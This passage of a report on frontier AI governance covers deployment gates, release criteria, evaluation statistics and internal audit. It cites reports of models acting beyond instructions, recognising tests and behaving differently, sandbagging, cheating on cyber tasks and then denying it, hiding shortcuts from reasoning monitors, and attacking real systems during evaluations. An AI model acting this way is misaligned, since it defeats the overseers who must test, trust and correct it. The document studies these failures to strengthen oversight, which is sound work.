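According to *Section 1* of an online summary of the system card, Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic reviewed for alignment before internal use. An alignment review checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams had 24 hours to examine the model before colleagues could use it in agentic tools, which let it take actions. *Section 4a* of the summary describes about a dozen lines of assessment running in parallel. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and an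 early version became available inside the company on 24 February 2026.

The review missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only later, in monitored internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and that Anthropic considered the final model greatly improved. Staff were therefore using riskier versions that customers never saw.

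More reviewers wouldn't necessarily have helped. If a fault appears only after a model has worked on one task for 30 hours, no 24-hour test can reveal it, however many run in parallel. Rare faults are almost as hard to find. One that occurs once in 10,000 sessions has about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a trial of 500 sessions.

OpenAI had a similar experience with a model it had trained to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use the model did things that the existing evaluations had not caught. In one case the model was told to post a result only in an internal channel, but it also published the result on a public website. Staff soon withdrew the post, but outsiders had already copied the method into their own work.

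OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep to its instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that evaluates whole sequences of actions rather than single actions. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This is encouraging, although OpenAI chose which situations to replay and graded the results itself.

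In both cases, a short check followed by a small, closely watched trial found more than the check alone. Approval for internal use should therefore also set how many people may use the model, for how long and with what access. Heron might go first to ten evaluators on an isolated network, then to fifty engineers who can let it read code but not change it, and to everyone only after several weeks without problems. Permission to run unattended overnight should be a separate decision, since both companies had trouble with such runs.

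### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) extended the company's testing to agents deployed only internally, if they are significant and substantially advance the frontier of capability. The required safeguards depend on the capability. At the level the company calls High, a model that could help novices make known biological weapons needs security controls during development, but needs safeguards against misuse only before external release. A model with High cyber ability also needs safeguards against its own misalignment before large-scale internal use. The framework lists only security controls for a model that speeds up AI research as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineering assistant would. This is odd, because such a model would do most of its work inside the company.

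OpenAI promised that if a model reached the Critical level, it would apply safeguards during development, even with no release planned, and would halt further development until it had specified what those safeguards must achieve. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that its Astra model might have Critical cyber ability. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. But smaller runs and some Astra training under the strictest controls continued, and the company wrote that it still had to extend the framework to cover training and deployment together. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether "might" counts as reaching the threshold and whether the August controls amount to a Critical standard, both of which OpenAI itself judges.

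Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on disclosure. The company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The report must cover any internal model that Anthropic determines could pose risks significantly beyond those in an earlier report, whether from high-stakes misalignment or automated research. Any model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose such risks well beyond those of every model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Without that rule, a model that staff started using just after one report's cut-off date could go unmentioned for about seven months.

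The 30 days start when the developer determines that there is extra risk, not when staff first use the model. If Heron's developer followed this policy, gave staff the model on 1 March and recognised the extra risk on 20 March, it would have until 19 April to publish, and staff could use Heron throughout. Anthropic also promises to explain in the next report how it decided on any such deployment and whether the decision still looks reasonable. That helps outsiders judge the company's decisions, but it doesn't set a condition that must be met before staff use a model. The closest the policy comes to such a condition is requiring the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, to approve relevant development and deployment decisions.

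*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a Google rule under which bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. This puts a named committee in charge, but in the quoted passage a test result triggers the review, rather than the start of internal use. Under that rule, a model that stayed below the thresholds could be made available to the whole staff without the committee's approval.

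### How strict this gate should be

The case for a light gate is that internal users are few, know the technology and can report problems quickly. Safety researchers also need early access to the newest models, and a strict gate delays them too. OpenAI dealt with this by moving safety and alignment jobs to its new environments first. The two internal trials suggest that too much caution could leave faults for customers to find.

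But the number of employees understates exposure. If a thousand staff each run ten agents, the company has ten thousand sessions running, many with access that no customer would get. The trials worked because they were small and staff watched them closely, which is a reason not to give everyone access in the first week. As the public post showed, an action inside the company can have irreversible effects outside it.

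Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that gates of this kind would work even if companies adopted them. His first objection is that blocking dangerous deployments comes too late, because thieves could steal a model or the methods behind it earlier. This is a good reason to put a gate before training as well. His second objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Under commercial pressure, reviewers will therefore probably accept weak arguments, and the company will continue with formal approval.

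That objection applies to OpenAI's September proposal too, though less to fixed limits on access. An auditor can check whether a training job had an internet connection without determining the model's intentions. One of Westover's own stopgaps, a rule that companies may not use a model for AI research until it is six months old, would also be easy to verify. But it would stop researchers from using their best tool for half a year, and Westover concedes that pausing too long could let an adversary build powerful AI first.

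Competition makes companies reluctant to accept strict gates on their own. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but it doesn't unconditionally promise to delay when competitors are close behind. OpenAI has called for common thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before proceeding. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it did not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass.

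Somebody would also have to check that companies kept to common thresholds, and outsiders see less of this stage than of any other. OpenAI's framework promises public results for "major deployments", but it is unclear whether that includes a model that only its staff use. An American policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), says that outside researchers usually arrive only after something has gone wrong. It recommends placing independent examiners inside the companies, much as the Pentagon stations inspectors in its contractors' factories. These examiners could see a training run before the model became a product, though they would need enough technical skill to understand it and an employer that the company doesn't pay.

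## Setting release criteria and testing the candidate

The company should write its release criteria for Heron before the evaluators have any results, and preferably before the final training run begins. By the time the research team freezes Heron as a release candidate, much of the company has used it and wants it released. Anyone setting the criteria then would already have a good idea of which ones Heron would meet.

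### Why the criteria come first

Suppose Heron, without its safeguards, solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks. If nobody has set a threshold, one manager can argue that 12 is low because 28 tasks remain unsolved, and another that it is alarming because last year's model solved two. Both arguments are reasonable, so the more senior manager will probably win. If the company set the threshold at "10 or more" in March, before the test, the managers have much less to argue about. Someone can still propose raising it to 15, but everyone will see that the proposal came after the result.

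Setting criteria early also makes it harder for a system to pass by luck. Suppose a filter lets through one attack in a thousand, and the company requires a test of 3,000 attacks without a failure. The filter has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the research team can resubmit it after each failure, with adjustments that make no real difference, it is slightly more likely than not to pass within 14 attempts. The criteria should therefore limit the number of attempts, or require a longer test with new attacks after each failure.

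A company has to know when it has a new model to test before it can apply a threshold. OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to every frontier model that it plans to release. The framework also applies to an existing model after a significant change, such as letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), if the earlier reports no longer reasonably fit. Minor updates count if they bring an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. That rule has a weakness, because nobody can discover an unexpected increase without testing for it. Running a small set of automated tests after every change would largely solve the problem.

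The criteria also have to fix the thresholds, the evidence, the time allowed and the people who may alter any of these. A short version for Heron might look like this:

| Subject | Heron's criteria, agreed on 2 March |
|---|---|
| New candidate | Any change to the model, its standing instructions, its filter or its tools, unless the evaluators exempt the change in writing |
| Dangerous ability | The copy without safeguards solves 10 or more of 40 unpublished hacking tasks |
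| Safeguard | If it does, the filter's failure rate must be below 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence |
| Unclear result | Counts as crossing the threshold until a deeper study settles the question |
| Time | 20 working days from the freeze, starting again if the candidate changes |
| Alterations | The approver may alter a criterion in writing after hearing the evaluators; once results arrive, only to make it stricter |

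An observed failure rate below 5 per cent does not meet the safeguard criterion if the test has too few trials. In Heron's earlier test, the filter failed three times in 100 trials. A filter with a true failure rate of 7.6 per cent would have three or fewer failures in about one such test in twenty, so 100 trials are too few to rule out a rate that high. Twelve failures in 400 trials, the same observed rate, would rule out anything above about 4.8 per cent and meet the criterion. Without the rule on unclear results, running too few trials for lack of time would count in the model's favour.

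A ban on relaxing the criteria after the results arrive should make an exception for faulty tests. If five of the 40 tasks prove impossible to solve, the evaluators should be able to drop them. Someone who hasn't seen Heron's score should decide which tasks are broken, and the evaluators should report the score both with and without those tasks.

OpenAI allows itself a broader exception. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements. It promises to do so only if the overall risk of severe harm doesn't meaningfully increase, to acknowledge the change publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Those conditions are worth having, but the exception still lets OpenAI lower its standard in response to a competitor when it already knows how its own model performed.

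Companies have few shared standards to copy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, belongs to a ten-member international network. That network completed its first best-practice guidance only in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### From a frozen candidate to an evidence package

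To freeze Heron, the research team stops changing it and stores a copy that nobody can alter. The evaluators then compute a fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the files. The fingerprint must cover the model, its standing instructions, the filter and the list of tools. Changing one word in the instructions would produce a completely different string. Every test result should include the fingerprint so that anyone can later check which version was tested.

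Automated tests come next because they are quick and cheap to repeat. OpenAI calls its own Scalable Evaluations and runs them on every model the framework covers. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set beforehand at which the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The testers try to elicit as much capability from the model as a skilled attacker could. They use its most powerful settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding (the software through which a model uses tools and works on long tasks). If OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the testers should also fine-tune the model, because an attacker could do the same.

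OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since somebody may later find a better way to use it. Some models may also deliberately perform below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tries to find a testing method that overcomes the sandbagging, and otherwise assumes a cautiously high estimate of the model's real ability.

The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". Deep dives include laboratory studies, work by outside evaluators and red-teaming, in which experts try to elicit dangerous behaviour from the model. Suppose Heron solves nine tasks with one scaffold and 13 with another. Two experienced security specialists might then spend a week on similar problems with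 Heron's help, while two others work without it. Comparing their results would show the approver how much Heron helps better than another 40 automated tasks would.

OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" as well as the indicative thresholds to decide, and this includes judging how reliable each test is. This is sensible, because a faulty test can produce a frightening score, but it also makes a bad result easier to explain away. To detect this, a company can record every case in which its judgement differed from the score, and in which direction. If nearly all the differences favour release, something other than the quality of the tests is probably influencing its judgement.

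Once a model has crossed a threshold, the evaluators test its safeguards. OpenAI first identifies the ways that severe harm could arise in the planned deployment. For each one, it chooses safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and the level each must reach. To prevent malicious users from causing harm with the model's help, OpenAI can rely on refusals, monitoring that catches misuse in time, or giving access only to people it trusts. For harm that the model could cause by itself, OpenAI might show that the model can't carry out the harmful task alone, or that human and automated oversight would stop it.

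The evidence goes into a Safeguards Report, which matches each route to harm with its safeguards and gives their measured effectiveness, the residual risk and any notable limits of the information. For Heron, one route might be a single open request for help with an attack, and another might be a series of questions that each look innocent. A filter that examines one message at a time could catch the first and miss the second, so the report should give a separate result for each route.

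OpenAI expects most deployments to need few safeguards or stress tests beyond those it has already prepared. Reusing safeguards saves a lot of time, but a filter that worked with last year's model may not work with a new one. Evaluators should at least rerun the old attacks on the new candidate.

OpenAI first used this version of the framework for its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, and neither reached the High threshold in any of the three categories. Fifteen months later, OpenAI treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, including the cheapest, as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI can treat a model as High without proof that it is dangerous. It took the same approach to Astra, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This will delay some harmless models,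 but it is the right way to handle doubt when a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm.

In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. By August, the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Heron's evidence package would contain the equivalent of both OpenAI reports, plus material that such reports easily omit. The evaluators should list the runs they discarded and the tests they didn't finish, explain every departure from the criteria, and attach any dissent. They should also write the summary themselves, because it may be the only part a busy approver reads. The approver should be able to trace any number in the summary to the raw transcripts behind it.

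### What a clean result proves

Suppose the research team improves Heron's filter and freezes a new candidate, and the evaluators find no failures in 3,000 attacks. That sounds close to proof that the filter works. To see how much it proves, call the filter's true failure rate *p* and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

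(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001

The bound is therefore about 0.1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of trials, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer. If Heron has 10 million conversations a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out 10,000. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the evaluators would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

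This calculation assumes that every conversation is as dangerous as a test attack, and most aren't. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attempted cyberattack, Heron receives 1,000 attempts a day, and the same bound permits about one failure a day. The evaluators therefore need an estimate of how often people will attempt attacks, perhaps from the telemetry of an earlier model.

Other assumptions make the result look better than it is. The 3,000 attacks may be 100 attacks, each in 30 slightly different wordings. If the filter treats all 30 versions alike, the evaluators have only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to about 3 per cent. Attackers can also try repeatedly. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent per attempt, a person who makes 700 independent attempts has an even chance of getting through, so limiting repeated attempts may reduce the risk more than slightly improving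 the filter. Attackers also invent new methods, and a test of old methods provides little evidence about how the filter will handle new ones.

Finding one failure in 3,000 trials, rather than none, raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent. But if that failure exposes a method that anyone could copy, the real failure rate could rise to nearly 100 per cent on the day somebody publishes the method. The evaluators should therefore report what kind of failure they found as well as how many.

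### Anthropic's move from fixed levels to Risk Reports

A company may not be able to set its thresholds and evidence requirements years ahead. Anthropic tried to from 2023 until early 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. The policy required Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

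On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced much of this. It kept its existing protections and still named capabilities that would concern it, but it dropped the commitment to pause and turned the more demanding future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It also replaced the fixed levels with the periodic Risk Reports.

In each Risk Report, Anthropic describes the threats it considered, the evidence about its models, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. It must explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and disclose any noteworthy departures from the practices described in the previous report. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release. If it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model, but it can release a model that it considers only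 slightly better between reports.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. It also says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report a further argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached the next level. Doing so could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. They also value that the reports cover internal models and explain why the company decided to proceed, which no other frontier company then did in a structured way.

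Williams and Freund also raise serious objections. They think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, although they had doubted that it would ever really pause. Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and other companies may cite its example when they weaken their own promises. Williams and Freund started out rather negative but became more positive because they think an honest policy is better than a strict one that nobody will follow.

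The threshold for automated AI research illustrates a drawback of the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The February policy had only a much higher threshold, at which a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the July version, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically for reasons likely to involve automated research. Anthropic concedes that thresholds that models would reach sooner, with lighter requirements, might be sensible.

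Anthropic has also revised the policy often, issuing five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. Anthropic publishes each version with a record of what changed, so outsiders can follow the revisions. But a policy that changes about once a month gives evaluators little certainty when their model takes longer than that to develop.

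The strongest argument for the new system is about incentives, but it applies to Risk Reports as well. A company that reports an unacceptable risk can expect bad publicity and attention from regulators, so it still has a reason to understate the risk. Risk Reports also make it harder to separate evaluation from approval. An evaluator can compare a score with a fixed threshold without considering what the company should do next, but deciding whether benefits justify a risk requires forming a view on the release.

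A company can combine the two systems. It can set the tests, the number of trials and the deadline for each candidate shortly before the freeze, when it knows which tests it will use. It can then leave the overall judgement to a periodic report. Anthropic's reasons for abandoning levels defined years ahead don't apply to criteria written a few weeks ahead.

### How testing goes wrong

The simplest way to weaken a test is to shorten it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety testing from months to days. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its revised framework shortly after these reports. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated tests to keep up. Automation shortens some of the work, but a laboratory study or a search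 for rare faults takes about as long as before.

OpenAI's practice has since changed. At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and continued testing before the wider release. Because of this change and the training pauses in August, the 2025 reports are a poor guide to how long OpenAI tests a model now. If companies published the date they froze each candidate beside its release date, outsiders could see how much time the evaluators had.

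Even a thorough test is of little use if the company releases a different version of the model. After the freeze, for example, an engineer may compress Heron to make it cheaper to run. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for compressed or fine-tuned versions of a model that it has judged to be below the High threshold, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. That is reasonable for capability tests, but fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without making it more capable, so the evaluators should still repeat the safeguard tests. Comparing fingerprints will reveal the change, and running a few hundred of the original tests on the production system will show whether it affects the results.

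A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated a real security incident in simulation to see how several models would behave. They left GPT-6 Astra out of some results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the findings. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Anthropic models, but they thought this might be partly because it was more aware that it could be in a test.

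The opposite error is at least as worrying. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 often concluded, for poor reasons, that real people were part of a simulation. A model that misbehaves in a test because it thinks the situation is fake may therefore misbehave in a real situation too. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such misbehaviour as important evidence of a fault. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test. Evaluators can report results separately for runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test and runs in which it doesn't. A large difference between the two groups would be a warning.

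Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing what it does. In one comparison, six of seven models frequently carried out attacks that, when asked separately, they said would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was a real person, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. AISI considers finding out whether a model will misbehave a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring what it can do.

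Cheating can make a score meaningless, because a model that finds the answer by a shortcut may lack the skill the task should measure, or may have it and never need to use it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models AISI examined cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Evaluators should therefore read the transcripts of successful runs as carefully as those of failed ones.

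The risk of shared errors grows when the company uses Heron to write or grade tests of Heron itself. Language models that grade answers tend to favour their own, which researchers call self-preference bias. If Heron grades itself, it may give high marks to answers with the faults that the evaluators most need to find. The evaluators can check for this by mixing in answers from people and other models, hiding the source of each answer, and having experts regrade a sample.

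Training can spoil evidence before the evaluators see the model. Many evaluators read a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a task, to check whether it plans to break a rule. Suppose the research team penalises Heron for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applies the penalty to this text too. Heron could then avoid the penalty by continuing to take shortcuts but no longer mentioning them. Evaluators would see fewer mentions of shortcuts and might take this for progress.

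Anthropic has disclosed a related mistake. In about 8 per cent of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, the code that calculated the reward had access to the model's written reasoning. This doesn't prove that the model learned to hide anything, but it makes the reasoning less trustworthy. The research team should record every such error and pass the record to the evaluators with the candidate. The evaluators can then compare what the model wrote with what it did, and give the written reasoning less weight if the two often differ.

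Written reasoning can mislead even without an error in training. When the models in the UK researchers' simulations went ahead with an attack, they explicitly considered real-world harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A monitor that checked only for stated bad intentions would have missed many attacks, and one that relied on the model's justifications could have missed others, because Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets weren't real.

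### Evaluators need controls too

A test of dangerous abilities can itself do damage. In July 2026 AISI ran seven models on cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. To measure what a skilled attacker could do with them, it gave the models open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of the 122 runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

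Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 acted against a real open-source software project unrelated to the test. A human maintainer stopped the attempt, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it acknowledged that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on the 28th, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran, and such a system might have caught the behaviour days earlier. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The same gradual acceptance of risk preceded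 the loss of Columbia, although here the danger grew because the models improved.

Faults in the test also made its results harder to interpret. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to the model without going beyond the permitted task. That may have encouraged the behaviour, though Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. One run also left material online that later runs found and used, so the 122 runs were not independent trials.

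AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. An instruction would probably have helped, but the later simulations suggest it wouldn't have been enough. When the researchers added an explicit warning not to attack to the model's summary of its earlier work, Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 trials. An instruction from the user might have more effect, but AISI (2026) concluded after the investigation that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

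AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access controls, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. It then resumed most of its testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

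Closing the network only helps if somebody checks that it is closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, so its mistake affected several tests.

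Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth because the search overlooked a set of transcripts. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment before each run takes a few minutes and would have been much less work than searching the transcripts.

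Evaluators often work with the most dangerous version of a model the company has, because they need it without its safeguards. Their tests therefore need at least the controls that apply to a training run, including a closed network by default, live monitoring and someone outside the test who can stop it. A test that needs the internet should have separate approval, for a limited list of addresses and a fixed period. These limits may prevent the tests from showing everything a model could do for a real attacker. If so, evaluators should record the limits in the evidence package and treat the measured ability as a minimum.

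## Auditing the organisation as well as the model

The evaluators' report on Heron can't show whether the company released the version they tested or kept to the approver's conditions. Auditors are responsible for checking both, which takes less knowledge of machine learning than evaluation but much more reading of logs.

### What an auditor checks

Suppose Heron has been in use for two months when the auditors open its file. They first check whether the tests were valid. They confirm that the fingerprint on the results matches the frozen candidate and that the evaluators explained every run they discarded. They may also rerun twenty of the 400 attacks on the filter to see whether the answers agree with the report. An honestly reported test can still be invalid. For example, if the research team had trained the filter on half of the attack prompts, the failure rate would mean very little.

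The auditors then check that the controls ran. A settings file that lists a filter as switched on is weak evidence, because some traffic may never pass through the filter. The auditors can get better evidence by choosing a harmless phrase that the filter should block and sending it through every route to the model, including the website, the customers' programming interface and the contractors' tools. This check would probably have caught the fault described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which left the filters off for contractors' traffic for eleven months. Even a perfect evaluation of the model would have missed this, because the fault was outside the model.

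Auditors need to compare records with events in both directions. They can pick approved changes from the register and check on the servers that each happened as described, which will expose false entries. To find unregistered changes, they have to start from the servers and look for the matching approvals. The rule of three also applies here: if 5 per cent of changes skipped approval, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, compared with only 64 per cent for a sample of 20.

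All this depends on the company having kept the logs. After Claude models reached real systems from supposedly closed test environments, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from those environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. The office had asked once before, but Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the question. An internal auditor could have asked the evaluation team the same question a year earlier, when a bad answer would have caused only embarrassment.

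Finally, the auditors check whether the decision followed the rules. They look at whether the approver had the authority to sign, whether the evidence package arrived before the signature, and whether anyone relaxed a criterion after seeing the results. They don't ask whether they would have released Heron themselves, because an auditor who helps make a decision will later have to audit their own work.

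An outside organisation can do an evaluation or an audit, so readers can't tell which one it did from its name alone. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) spent ten business days testing how much the model might speed up AI research. METR described the work as "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". The work was therefore an evaluation, and a reader who took it for an audit would wrongly believe that someone had verified such claims for Anthropic.

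### An audit team inside the company

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett argued for an in-house audit team because dangerous abilities can appear unnoticed and developers didn't seem to follow established risk management practice. The team could identify practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and take reports from whistleblowers. Schuett conceded that audits add friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefit depends entirely on whether particular people can recognise bad practices. Capture is probably the worst of these problems in a company whose founder dominates the board, because reporting to the board then gives the auditors little protection.

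In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe what an internal audit team might do. They saw little evidence that existing outside checks went beyond particular models and security certificates to cover a developer's governance or its compliance with its own safety framework. They propose dividing the work into three levels, which a company can combine.

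| What the auditors examine | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model: whether ability tests and safeguards work as claimed | Fast | High | High |
| The systems around it: access controls, logs, monitoring, incident response | At a medium rate | Medium | Medium |
| Governance: who decides, who can object, what the board hears | Slowly | Low | Low |
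| All of these together | Slowly | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, but the reasons are persuasive. A model audit needs scarce specialists at the busiest moment before a release, and its findings go out of date quickly because attackers keep inventing methods. Auditors of ordinary computer systems already know how to examine access controls and logs. They can establish whether the company would notice somebody getting past Heron's filter, but not how often people get past it. A governance audit needs little more than interviews and documents, so it can miss what is happening on the machines. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that criminals breached in 2017. It had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it had not patched known vulnerabilities.

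A company that already has competent evaluators should probably start by auditing its systems and governance. More model tests would repeat the evaluators' work, while perhaps nobody has checked whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts.

#### Employees or outsiders

An in-house audit team knows the company well, can follow a repair until it is finished and works behind the company's own security. Outsiders may still suspect it of reviewing its own work. They may be right if it recruits from the safety team, since a new auditor might inspect controls that she designed last year. Banks handle this with a cooling-off period, during which the auditor does not audit her old work.

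An outside firm can start sooner and brings experience from other companies. But the company has to share more secrets with it, and a firm that also sells consultancy has a reason to keep its client happy. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company plans the work and hires specialists for parts of it. The executive can examine the most sensitive files personally and show the specialists only what they need. However, people may lose track of who is responsible for which finding.

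The choice needn't be permanent. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then moved to a shared arrangement, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. That sequence would suit a growing AI company better than hiring a full audit department before anyone there knows what an audit involves.

#### How often

The IIA's standards require internal auditors to reassess an organisation's risks at least once a year, and its guidance recommends a quarterly review of the audit plan. Companies typically audit their riskiest areas annually. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so three could be released between annual audits.

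If a control breaks at a random moment and the next audit always finds the fault, annual audits leave it broken for six months on average, and quarterly audits for about six weeks. Auditing everything quarterly would be hard to sustain, though, because each audit takes weeks and draws on the same engineers and safety staff. Schuett calls the result "assurance fatigue". Tired staff may start giving auditors whatever answer will end the meeting soonest.

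Gomez and colleagues therefore want some subjects audited more often than others. Annual audits suit governance, which changes slowly. More frequent audits suit an area that has just had a serious incident, and an unplanned review of six to eight weeks can deal with a sudden problem. Software can check some systems continuously. An eleven-month fault like the one in Anthropic's contractor traffic could begin and end between two annual audits, but a program that sent a test phrase through each route every morning would find it within a day.

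The program itself can fail, so somebody has to audit it too, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge the risk of an infinite regress of audits. In practice, a company can stop after one more step, in which an auditor switches off a filter in a test copy of the service twice a year and checks whether the alarm goes off.

#### Access to secrets

Auditors need access to make judgements, but each additional person with access to a model's weights increases the risk of a leak or loss. Gomez and colleagues sort the information that auditors may need by what it can establish. Organisation charts and board minutes show how the company intends to govern itself. Manuals and system documents show whether a control could work if people followed the instructions. To learn whether it did work, auditors need interviews and incident records, and often technical material such as logs and raw test results.

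Auditors can answer most audit questions without the weights. They need the filter's logs to check that it ran, and they may need only documents to check a test method, as when METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous fine-tuning. If the material is more sensitive, a company can limit how much an auditor sees and for how long. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, read the written reasoning of o3 and o4-mini. Auditors can also work in a closed room from which nothing can be copied.

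If the company still refuses, the auditors should offer what their profession calls limited assurance, and state what they did not see. A statement such as "we examined the design of the monitoring but not its logs" is more useful than a general opinion that the monitoring is sound.

### External audits and levels of assurance

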